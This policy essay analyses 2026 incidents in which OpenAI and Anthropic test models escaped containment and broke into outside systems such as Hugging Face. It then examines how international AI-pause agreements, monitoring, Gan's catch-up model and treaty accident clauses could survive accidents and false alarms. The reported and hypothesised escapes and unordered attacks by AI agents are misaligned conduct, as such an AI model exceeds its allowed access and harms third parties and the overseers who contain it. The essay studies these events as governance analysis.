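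Another OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet in September, despite two months of extra security work. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. This pause was broader than August's two weeks without reinforcement learning, although the second accident seems to have been much smaller than the first. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

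European regulators took longer to act. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the law has a research exemption, which might cover internal tests.

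The investigations could make companies more careful, but also less open. Anthropic searched for and found its break-ins, and reported them before two of the victims had noticed. If the Commission fined it as heavily as a company that hid the same facts, the next company would have less reason to search its old test records. A smaller penalty for self-reported accidents would avoid this, as in the calculation of what an apology should cost.

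### Did the accidents set off racing?

Racing means speeding up development and cutting precautions for fear that a rival will get ahead. If the accidents had caused racing, we would expect rivals to have brought releases forward, shortened their tests or cited OpenAI's failure as a reason to loosen their own rules. The table compares the main companies' announcements with their releases.

| Company | Restraint it announced | Major release in September |
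|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two-week pause in some training; largest run on hold | GPT-6 Astra, early in the month |
| Anthropic | Stopped cybersecurity evaluations in July; called for a slower pace on 12 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September |
| Google | Hassabis endorsed the call for a slower pace | Gemini 4, 30 September |

All three companies released their most capable models yet within eleven weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model that advances the frontier in coding and problem-solving. OpenAI released Astra less than a month after deciding that it might have critical hacking abilities. Google unveiled Gemini 4 the day before OpenAI's second pause ended, a date given in Schoon's *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (2026). By November, OpenAI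 and Anthropic had released newer versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

These releases show that the companies kept competing, but not that the accidents made them speed up. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, released the next version nearly three months later, and released the one after that within another three months, which looks more like an ordinary schedule than a rush. Companies also begin training a model months before they release it, so they must have started work on the September models before anyone knew about Hugging Face. The effect of the accidents on training decisions may not show until 2027.

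Precautions are a better test, and OpenAI increased its own. The company now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation in which its stronger models use tools, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing the work requires. Unlike a two-week pause, this monitoring puts a company at a disadvantage to any rival that doesn't do it for as long as it continues. No rival has publicly cited OpenAI's accident as a reason to monitor less. But companies don't publish comparable figures on how long they test each model, so they could have reduced testing without outsiders noticing.

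It makes sense that rivals did not retaliate. The bombs that fell on London in 1940 hurt Britain, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face gave OpenAI no advantage over Anthropic or Google. It delayed OpenAI's research and embarrassed the company. A competitor could gain by carrying on as before, and had no reason to loosen the containment on its own tests, since its models might then get out.

Racing may have helped cause the accidents. Coxon thought OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards AI that could improve itself, and both companies admitted they had tested powerful models without some of the monitoring they used elsewhere. Neither blamed competition for this. The companies had removed safeguards to measure what the models could do, but that doesn't explain why nobody was watching the tests closely enough.

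### Stronger restraint, or nothing to break?

OpenAI's behaviour supports the view that accidents strengthened restraint. The company accepted delays and a permanent rise in computing costs, then stopped more of its work after a smaller accident. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic suspended a whole category of tests and searched for failures that nobody had accused it of. Sacrifices like these make an apology believable, but most of the evidence for them comes from the companies themselves. METR and Redwood investigated how OpenAI's models had behaved, but it isn't clear whether anyone outside the company checked the pauses.

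The public statements are weak evidence that the companies changed their behaviour. Employees asked for tools to slow down later, executives endorsed a slower pace without agreeing on a speed, and the companies kept releasing their most powerful models. The pauses are stronger evidence, because a company that only wanted to sound careful would hardly have stopped its own training twice. There would be more reason for doubt if, a year from now, the embedded evaluators had not arrived or had nothing to report.

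A simpler explanation for the lack of retaliation is that there was no mutual restraint to break. Each company contains its models and leaves their reasoning alone mostly for its own benefit, and none has made this conditional on its rivals doing the same. Even OpenAI's release clause probably doesn't cover a model that escapes during testing. The events of 2026 therefore show that companies can become more careful after their own accidents, at least for a few months, but they are little evidence of whether an agreement between companies would survive an accident.

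That would change if companies adopted the limits on progress that Amodei proposed. Suppose a company agreed to cap the computing power in its training runs, and a software error let one run continue over a weekend. The company might end up with a better model than its rivals. The rivals would then have to decide whether to believe the overrun was an accident, and whether the company should be allowed to keep the model.

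## Could an international AI agreement survive an accident or a false alarm?

If a training run exceeded an agreed limit, the United States and China would find the matter harder to settle than two American companies would, because each government would suspect the other of ordering the run. No agreement between states yet limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build, and agreements to slow or stop AI development exist only as proposals. The United States and China did agree in 2024 to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests building on that. The American think tank IFP wants the two governments to use their existing dialogue on AI to prepare ways of verifying a later agreement.

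### What the proposals do about a suspected breach

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a full treaty in November 2025. It would halt, possibly for decades, progress towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). Countries would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. They would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence and monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

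A country that suspected a breach could demand an explanation. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the demand and five days to answer it, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer didn't settle the matter, the accuser could request an inspection, and inspectors would get access within 24 hours of the order. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to order the inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. If one accused the other, the accused country could block the inspection.

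A country with "credible evidence" that another was working towards superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres, without the council's consent. The draft makes these a last resort, to be tried after sanctions except in emergencies, and the council would review each one afterwards. The target must not retaliate if the attack met the treaty's requirements. But after a false alarm, the target would know that it had not cheated and would be unlikely to agree that the evidence had been credible. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines, hoping countries would wait for a ruling before attacking.

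In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that countries could deter one another by threatening sabotage, even without a treaty. A country that tried to dominate the world through AI would have to expect rivals to disable its projects, first by cyberattack and if necessary by bombing its data centres. Under this arrangement, a false alarm could lead to an attack. An accident could also cause a false alarm, because a country whose training run fails may be unable to tell a software fault from sabotage.

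The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a different course, called Plan A. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two countries would trace an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect.

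If the deal broke down, the two sides would destroy the chips installed since it began. Each might hold kill switches for the other's new data centres. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that neither could easily defend them. Each could still destroy its own before the other seized them. A false alarm could then cost both countries an enormous investment without killing anyone.

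Plan A's proponents don't expect it to be safe. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of them, cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50% chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades in its first ten years. The writer puts the chance of a covert project overtaking the deal, or being on track to, at around 20%.

### Why alarms are certain

Suppose inspectors monitor 200 sites, each with a 1% chance per year of an innocent breach or a false alarm. The chance of at least one in a year would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, and on average there would be two. Over a five-year pause like Plan A's, the chance of none would be about 1 in 23,000. Even if each site's yearly chance were only 0.1%, there would still be a 63% chance of at least one in five years.

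Two hundred sites is not many compared with the more than 700 nuclear facilities that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors with over 1,400 cameras, 400 other sensors and 23,000 seals.

The calculation assumes that the sites fail independently. If they all ran the same monitoring software, one bad update could set off alarms at dozens of them on the same day. Years without an alarm would be more common, but simultaneous alarms would look much more like a country breaking out of the agreement than a single alarm would.

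Nearly all the alarms could be innocent. Suppose monitors raise an average of two innocent alarms a year, there is a 4% chance each year that one side starts a covert project, and monitors catch half of these projects within the year. They would raise an average of only 0.02 real alarms a year, so about 99 alarms in 100 would be innocent. The agreement would last about six months on average if the parties treated every alarm as cheating, but monitoring would not deter cheating if they dismissed them all.

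### Gan's clock

Governments therefore have to investigate, and the time they have depends on how fast a cheat could catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower progresses partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning it picks up what the leader has already worked out.

If the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. The follower therefore needs longer than six months to catch up. In the simplest version of the model, the catch-up time in months is

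ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*,

where *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If *u* is 3.9 and *δ* is 13.2%, catching up takes 12 months. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time it needs to restart its own programme.

The longer a pause in AI development lasts, the less time the leader has to respond to cheating, because countries can keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause can therefore do research twice as fast as it could at the start, and catches up in 8.6 months instead of 12. After two years it needs only 5.7 months, so the leader has less than half the original time to respond even though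 its lead is the same size.

Monitoring costs more when the response window is shorter, because it has to expose cheating faster. In Gan's example, which is a prisoner's dilemma, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond, while the rival gets 0.6. If monitoring would expose cheating an average of *m* times per month and the response window is *w* months, the chance of exposing it in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A country caught cheating in time gets 1 instead of 3.2, because its rival resumes racing. Cheating stops being profitable once the chance of exposure reaches 32%, which requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.

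Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. Since each gains only 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The window therefore has to be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to this length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the two countries could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would reduce their payoffs by more than they gain from cooperating.

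| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

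These figures depend on chosen inputs, including illustrative payoffs, and Gan warns against reading them as estimates of how long a treaty would last. Gan gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window shrinks too, cooperation could end in month 12.4. The example treats being overtaken as decisive, although in the same model a leader that waited out a full three-year pause would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Even with the 32% chance of exposure that makes cheating unprofitable, a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time.

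The trend is more reliable than the dates. The longer a pause has lasted, the faster a cheater will catch up, as long as it can use the growing stock of chips.

### Less time to investigate and forgive

Gan assumes that every finding of a breach is true. If false alarms are possible, the response window must leave time to investigate as well as to restart. For example, monitors might take four months to notice a secret programme, and the leader might need one month to restart.

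| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Time left to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 2.1 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.7 months |

After two years, investigators would have about three weeks, whereas the United States took about four years to resolve its question about the unfamiliar Soviet silos. A government also wouldn't know when a suspected programme had begun, so a cautious one would assume it had less than three weeks.

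Investigating every alarm would also shorten the agreement. In Gan's model, a two-month investigation before a restart has the same effect as a restart that takes two months, so cooperation lasts until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, both countries could spend two months investigating each alarm and still cooperate until month 25.4.

Gan's payoffs also suggest that a government should abandon the pause only if it is more than 79% sure that the breach is real. If the alarm is real, restarting gives the government 1 instead of 0.6, a gain of 0.4. If the alarm is false, restarting sets off a race and gives it 1 instead of 2.5, a loss of 1.5. The break-even probability is therefore 1.5/1.9. A government that is 53% sure, like the injured side in the first worked example of an ambiguous breach, should wait.

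As in that example, the answer changes if being exploited would be a disaster. If waiting while a rival advanced were worth −5 instead of 0.6, the threshold would fall to 20%, and a 53% suspicion would far exceed it.

A high threshold weakens deterrence, because a cheat need not fear an alarm too weak to make its rival restart. Only convincing evidence should therefore count towards *m*. An agreement that forgives doubtful cases needs better monitoring than one that punishes them, and it needs convincing evidence sooner as the pause goes on.

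### Can verification stop the clock?

Plan A expects verification to keep cheaters from gaining much. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. A covert project would have to use smuggled chips and could not keep pace with projects in the open. One Plan A author estimates that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. If so, most alarms would concern something too small to matter, and governments could take their time responding.

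This argument is strong, but a covert project with 0.5% of the world's chips would make more than 0.5% of the progress. If quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, the project would work at about 7% of the speed of one that used all the chips. It could also copy from others. Plan A's most open version would publish training methods so that outsiders could check them, and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that covert projects could use 38% of the resulting progress. Keeping the methods secret would reduce this share to 7%, but outsiders would learn almost nothing about safety.

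In Gan's account, a covert project's catch-up time shrinks because its computing power grows along with everyone else's. If inspectors tracked every new chip, the project would have only the chips it had hidden at the start, and its catch-up time would largely stop shrinking. A false alarm in the third year would then be nearly as easy to investigate as one in the first.

Tracking chips doesn't help if a country openly takes over the monitored data centres on its own territory. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the research group Forethought uses "dry tinder" to mean the computing power that builds up during a pause. It worries that if the deal collapsed, the race would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had never been a deal. A collapse over a false alarm would therefore do more harm the longer the pause had lasted, and Gan's shrinking window would leave less time to prevent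 it.

Plan A's main answer is to destroy the new chips. *Additional research for Plan A* describes another answer, limiting computing power instead of relying mainly on limits on algorithms. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council cap chip production for the same reason. Either limit would slow Gan's clock, but countries would have to give up some harmless uses of those chips.

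Much of the technology for verification isn't ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement if they had the political will. But the vast majority of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research, and until then inspectors would need physical access to data centres. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also found workable approaches, but expected severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons.

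*Plan A by AI 2040* expresses the hope that reliable lie detection will eventually make agreements more stable, because anyone who cheats will need "an excuse for not being willing to prove that they aren't cheating". Lie detection could help to separate accidents from deliberate breaches. It would be less useful for finding out whether a breach had occurred, since a sincere but false denial, such as Hitler's about the *Athenia*, would pass the test.

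### Leaving instead of cheating

A government that can't determine what caused an alarm may prefer to leave the agreement, so the terms for leaving affect what happens after an accident. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Finke surveyed earlier arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none set out conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Most only specified how a single country could withdraw.

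Finke recommends that limits on AI last five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. Any country could leave after "extraordinary events" with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken so far. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months' notice, and the departing country must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

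A long notice period for withdrawal gives both sides time to discover that an alarm was false. But a government that thinks its rival could overtake it in six months won't wait twelve to respond, and may secretly restart before it leaves. A four-month notice period is shorter than all the catch-up times in Gan's example, though it would use up most of the one after two years.

In Gan's model, a pause set to end in less than a year would be fairly easy to keep, because a follower that needs 12 months to catch up would gain nothing by cheating. But Finke points out that developers who expect the limits to lapse could spend the final months preparing to race. Repeatedly renewing a short pause would not avoid the problem Gan describes unless the countries also stopped adding chips.

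Finke also considers relaxing the limits once AI stops causing harmful incidents. Anyone who wanted to keep the limits could then stage an incident, much as extremists stage attacks to wreck peace talks. A period without incidents would also be weak evidence that more powerful systems were safe.

### How AI differs from bombs, gas and nuclear tests

Like the leaks from underground nuclear tests, an accidental breach of an AI agreement would often bring little advantage. A three-month training run that continued for two extra days would use about 2% more computing power than planned, which is unlikely to change the balance between two countries. But the overrun might be the visible part of a much larger breach. Rivals could forgive a small overrun more easily if they could check that it wasn't part of a larger one.

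An AI breach is also easier to reverse than most wartime ones, at least in principle. A country can delete a model it should not have trained, whereas Britain and Germany could not undo the sinking of the *Athenia*. Proving the deletion is harder, because a copy takes up little space and satellites can't observe its removal as they could the demolition of the Krasnoyarsk radar. Researchers also can't forget a better training method they found by accident. The treaty draft therefore requires each country to set up secure ways of reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries".

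The time available to investigate a suspected violation would fall somewhere between what a bombing war allows and what a nuclear treaty allows. Britain retaliated the night after bombs fell on London, while the argument over Soviet test yields lasted more than a decade. The 12 months at the start of Gan's example would be ample for a serious investigation. If AI systems sped up AI research much more than Gan assumes, that time could shrink to weeks, and a procedure designed for the first year might be useless within a year.

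Large breaches would be easier to detect than small ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips from its size and power use, but that finding clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. A few researchers looking for a better algorithm might leave no physical trace. Even at a known site, inspectors would have to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one, which would be more like estimating Soviet test yields from a distance than tracing nuclear debris to its source.

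An AI system could commit a breach that no human had ordered, and this is the biggest difference from past cases. The nearest historical parallel is a subordinate who exceeds his orders, such as a U-boat captain, but a government can question him and put him on trial. OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. If a Chinese system did the same to an American laboratory during a pause, the attack would look like espionage, and Beijing might deny it sincerely. Many copies of the system could also act at once, which would make the attack look even more deliberate.

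"Our AI did it" would also be a convenient excuse for a government that had ordered the attack. The government could make the excuse more believable by handing over the system's logs and shutting down every copy, which would be a real sacrifice if the system was valuable. Even a true explanation would not fully reassure the other side, because it would mean the country could not control its own AI. If both sides feared losing control of AI more than they feared each other, they might tighten the limits together.

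Developers could also try to prevent such breaches by building AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. Scher and Thiergart thought a few years of work would probably make this feasible for 2024's systems, but that it might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

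## What terms would let an AI agreement absorb an accident?

If an AI agreement had no terms for accidents, its parties would have to rely on general international law, which gives little weight to intent. Under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a "material breach" of a treaty between two countries entitles the injured country to suspend or end it. A breach is material if it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. An accidental overrun of a computing limit could meet this definition, which has no exception for mistakes.

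When a treaty has more than two parties, each may suspend its own obligations if a breach "radically changes the position of every party". Breaching a limit on AI would probably have that effect, since each country would accept the limit only because the others did.

The convention's timetable is slow. The injured country must give written notice and, except in cases of "special urgency", wait at least three months for objections. If the accused country objects and the two can't settle within a year, either can request conciliation. In the earlier example based on Gan's model, investigators have only about two months once a pause has lasted a year and a half, so a worried government would have good reason to plead urgency.

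Waiting also carries a legal risk. Under Article 45, a country that knows about a breach and acts as if it accepts that the treaty remains in force may lose the right to invoke that breach. This could discourage patience like Washington's over Soviet ventings. But Article 60 lets the parties write their own rules on breach, so an AI agreement could set shorter deadlines and provide that a country does not lose its rights by waiting. The United States never ratified the convention, which is another reason to put the rules in the agreement itself.

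### When international law excuses a breach

The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers, set out the general rules on excuses in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). These articles are not a treaty, though many reflect existing law. They make a government responsible for its officials' actions even when the officials disobey orders. A private company's conduct generally counts as the state's only if the state directed or controlled it, so an AI agreement would have to make each government responsible for all developers on its territory.

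The legal excuse that best fits an accident is force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it materially impossible to comply. A country can't use it if its own conduct caused the situation or if it had accepted the risk. In 1906, for example, French officers accidentally killed an American on a passing ship during firing practice, and France had to pay because the officers had been careless (Albader, 2023).

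Albader argues that force majeure should not excuse a state when its autonomous weapons malfunction, even if someone hacks them, because the state knew the risks when it deployed them. The same reasoning would rule out force majeure as an excuse for most metering faults, because the country chose the meter and could have stopped the training run earlier.

The injured country may respond with countermeasures, which means temporarily withholding something it owes the offender, but only to make the offender comply again. The response must be in proportion to the injury and reversible as far as possible, and it must end once the offender complies. Countermeasures can't include force, so the strikes on data centres in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would need some other legal basis. A country also may not take countermeasures against one that did nothing wrong, so a government that responds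 to a false alarm may commit the first real breach.

### An escape that costs something

Trade agreements usually have an escape clause, which lets a country temporarily suspend a promise without violating the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) explains why using the clause must carry a penalty. In its model, two governments play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which pressure from domestic firms to raise tariffs varies unpredictably. A government can comply, use the clause and accept the agreed penalty, or break the rule without accepting the penalty, which ends cooperation for good.

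Suppose breaking the rule normally gains a government 2, but gains 6 when the pressure is high, and future cooperation is worth 5.

| Cost of escaping | Normal pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escapes, for a net gain of 1 | Escapes, for a net gain of 5 |
| 4 | Complies | Escapes, for a net gain of 2 |
| 7 | Complies | Ends cooperation, for a net gain of 1 |

If the penalty for using an escape clause is too light, governments use the clause all the time, and if it is too heavy, a government under pressure abandons the agreement. If the penalty is in between, the government accepts it and then returns to the rule. No outside body has to enforce the penalty, because the government accepts it to keep its reputation.

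According to Rosendorff and Milner, Downs and Rocke argued in 1995 that uncertainty about domestic politics leads countries to agree on shorter punishments, and therefore on less cooperation. With an escape clause, countries can instead keep the punishment severe for breaking the rule without paying.

Trade law also suggests that countries favor the excuse with the lighter consequences. A country that used the main escape clause in the postwar trade treaty, the GATT, had to compensate exporters or face equivalent retaliation. If it accused the exporters of unfairly low prices instead, it owed nothing. Countries used this antidumping rule more than 2,000 times between 1970 and 2001. If an AI agreement penalized a country for admitting its own fault but not for blaming the inspectors' equipment, countries would probably blame the equipment often.

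Unlike the use of a trade agreement's escape clause, an accident is not a government's choice. The penalty for invoking an accident clause therefore has to make false excuses unprofitable and give operators a reason to maintain their meters. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, examine a closer parallel, in which each government has private information about the pressure it faces, just as only the offender may know whether its accident was real.

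### Management or enforcement?

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, doubt that penalties matter much. They argue that countries tend to keep their treaties, partly because officials follow established rules instead of recalculating the national interest every day, and that most breaches come from unclear terms, limited capacity or changes that governments can't control. They consider sanctions expensive and note that they are rarely used, so they think the parties should aim for an "acceptable" level of compliance and deal with breaches by consulting one another. They admit that nobody can measure how well countries comply in general, and that their starting point is an assumption.

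Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that good compliance may only mean that treaties require little. They compare judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by their mistakes. An orchestra that rarely rehearses can still play cleanly if it chooses easy music. The important measure is a treaty's depth, which is how far it moves countries from what they would have done anyway.

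In one model of a tariff agreement, starting from tariffs of 100%, the threat of a two-period punishment can sustain a 5% cut. Even a permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating, so deeper agreements need longer punishments.

The historical evidence is mixed. Downs and colleagues point out that two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons when a naval treaty allowed only 33,000, and that Japan broke the treaty systematically. These breaches were too plain to blame on unclear wording. But Downs and colleagues concede that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep arms cuts around the end of the Cold War with little provision for enforcement. They suspect political change in the Soviet Union had made the cuts easier than they look.

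The case of oil tankers fits both schools' explanations. Tanker operators widely ignored limits on dumping oil at sea until a 1978 agreement required separate ballast tanks. Inspectors could check the tanks in port, and compliance became almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes's side credits the greater transparency, while Downs and colleagues stress that ports could detain a ship, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The agreement introduced both changes together, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

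The terms an AI agreement needs depend on how much it requires. The management approach suits shallow promises, such as reporting incidents, and its remedies would be clearer definitions and help with faulty meters. A long pause would be a deep agreement, so it would need penalties that a government takes seriously. Harsher penalties do more damage when imposed by mistake, which makes an accident clause more necessary. In either case, high compliance would be weak evidence that the agreement works if its limit were too generous. Chayes and Chayes note that whaling countries fully respected their quotas while whale numbers crashed, because the quotas were too high.

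### What pilots gain by confessing

American aviation rewards people who report their own mistakes. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), pilots, mechanics and others can report safety problems through NASA rather than directly to the regulator that could punish them. The FAA may still record a violation, but according to Rotor & Wing International, it will not impose a fine or suspension if four conditions hold.

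According to Shackelford's *Changes to the Aviation Safety Reporting Program Increase Opportunities for Mechanics*, the violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime or an accident. The person must also have had no recorded violation in the previous five years and must file the report within ten days.

Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction Not as Easy* describes an appeal in which the authorities found that an airman had acted neither deliberately nor inadvertently. An AI agreement would face the same problem in classifying an operator who ignored a warning light. The parties should specify in the agreement whether carelessness counts as an accident.

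Companies that report themselves under a separate FAA programme have less protection. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warns that the FAA can refuse leniency if it doubts the company's qualifications. Companies have less reason to confess if they can't predict whether it will help them.

In these schemes, a regulator has authority over everyone, and a pilot who strays into the wrong airspace rarely gains much from it. The schemes are therefore better evidence about how to encourage honest reports than about how rivals would respond to them. NASA can also withhold a report from the FAA, whereas a rival government would insist on knowing about a breach. Countries could still report near misses to a neutral body in confidence and fully disclose only actual breaches.

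### Drafting the clause

The clause below is an illustration for two countries that limit the computing used in each training run. Its numbers are invented.

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Margin for error | A run may measure up to 3% over the limit, but a country's runs may average no more than 1% over in a year |
| Disclosure | The country reports a larger overrun within three days of when its operator knew or should have known |
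| Joint investigation | Investigators from both countries start within two days and finish within three weeks |
| Surrender | The offender returns the model to the limit and gives up the same amount of computing from its next run, or four times as much if the rival finds the breach first or the excuse proves false |
| Response | If the excuse fails or the offender misses a deadline, the injured country may withhold something of similar value for 90 days |
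| Repetition | The excuse is not available for a second breach with a known cause, or for a third of any kind within three years |

A margin gives countries a reason to treat 103% as the real limit, so the clause also needs a yearly average. Suppose the meters have a standard error of 1.5%. A country that aimed 2% over the limit would pass about three-quarters of its individual checks. But over 16 runs the random errors would mostly cancel, and it would fail the yearly check more than 99% of the time. The yearly check works only if the errors are independent, so both countries would have to calibrate the meters to remove any shared bias. The Threshold Test Ban allowance is a precedent for a margin, though a vaguer one.

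Three days is enough time to report that something happened, but not to explain why. The country should be free to give the cause later, because India's early explanation of its stray missile turned out to be incomplete. The words "should have known" are there because an operator could otherwise avoid discovering faults so that the deadline never started. Prompt disclosure also gives investigators more time, because they don't have to wait for monitors to notice the breach. In the example based on Gan's model, this would save most of four months.

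The investigation could become a cover for espionage, or the accused country could stall until nobody cared. The clause should list what investigators may see, such as meter logs, power records and software updates, and say that a country that refuses access can no longer claim the violation was an accident. Neither country should have a veto. Nelson (2018), in *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management*, argues that arms negotiators rarely have reliable probabilities and should value agreements that give them information. The best precedent is the joint measurement of American and Soviet nuclear explosions in 1988.

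Surrender matters most when investigators can't determine intent. Let *x* be the size of an overrun and *p* the chance that the rival discovers it. A country that reports the overrun loses the extra training and gives up another *x*, so it ends up *x* worse off than if it had complied. If it stays silent, it keeps *x* with probability 1 − *p* and loses 4*x* with probability *p*, for an average gain of *x*(1 − 5*p*). Reporting is better than silence when *p* is above 40%, and a deliberate overrun is unprofitable when *p* is above 20%. Below 20%, the clause can't deter cheating without a larger penalty or better monitoring.

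The models of costly apology support this term, and so does international law, which requires an offender to restore the earlier situation where it can. The extra computing is partly compensation for what the offender can't be made to return, such as a hidden copy of the model or its researchers' new knowledge.

An injured government could use an accident as a pretext for racing, so the clause limits the size and length of its response. The government could, for example, delay an agreed delivery of chips. The most obvious retaliation, training a larger model of its own, would add to the danger the agreement was meant to reduce. Downs and colleagues argue that a punishment must take away at least what the offender gained, whether or not that seems fair. The international rules instead base the size of a response on the injury. The agreement should specify one standard, or the two sides will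 argue about it during a crisis.

A country that loses the excuse after repeated breaches can't keep passing off deliberate violations as accidents every year. Aviation's five-year condition is a precedent, and the experiment by Arechar and colleagues suggests that people already judge excuses this way. A rival or a third party could abuse the rule by hacking a meter to cause another breach, so a breach should not count if investigators find that it was sabotage.

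### Hotlines and rules for AI encounters

A three-day deadline is too slow if an AI system is attacking another country's computers. Proposals for building confidence between countries from a 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, included crisis hotlines and sharing incident reports. An AI hotline would need engineers as well as diplomats, because the first useful message might be a list of the accounts an AI agent was using. It would help only if countries used it, as is true of the line between India and Pakistan.

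The defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed in 2021 that countries negotiate an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The naval rules on safe distances and simulated attacks would carry over fairly directly to drones and uncrewed ships. For AI agents on the internet, countries could ban test attacks on each other's laboratories and require developers to remain able to stop every agent they release. Such rules would make an attack easier to recognise as a breach, but they would not prove who launched it, since an attacker could imitate another country's agents.

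### An invented case: a faulty meter

Suppose countries A and B limit each training run to 100 units of computing. A's data centre has 27 equal blocks of chips. A software update makes the meter miss two of them, so after 100 days it shows 100 units when the run has used 108. The 8% overrun exceeds the 3% margin. The table starts the day after the run ends.

| Day | With no accident clause | With the drafted clause |
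|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's operator compares the meter with the power records and finds the gap. Officials keep quiet for fear of admitting a material breach. | The operator finds the gap and stops using the model. |
| 3 | Officials are still deciding what to do. | A reports the overrun and says it doesn't yet know the cause. |
| 5 | The model stays in use. | Joint investigators begin copying the logs. |
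| 12 | B notices the extra power use and demands an explanation. A blames the meter. | Investigators install the update on a spare meter, which misses the same two blocks. |
| 20 | B asks for the logs. A refuses, because no rule limits what B may see. | Investigators find the same fault at a second site and count it as part of one breach. |
| 26 | B learns that A knew about the overrun on day 1. | A deletes the later versions of the model and accepts a limit of 92 units on its next run. |
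| 30 | B pleads special urgency, suspends the limit and starts a run of 120 units. | B closes the case. |
| 45 | A accuses B of breaking the agreement and starts a larger run too. | Both countries keep to the limit. |

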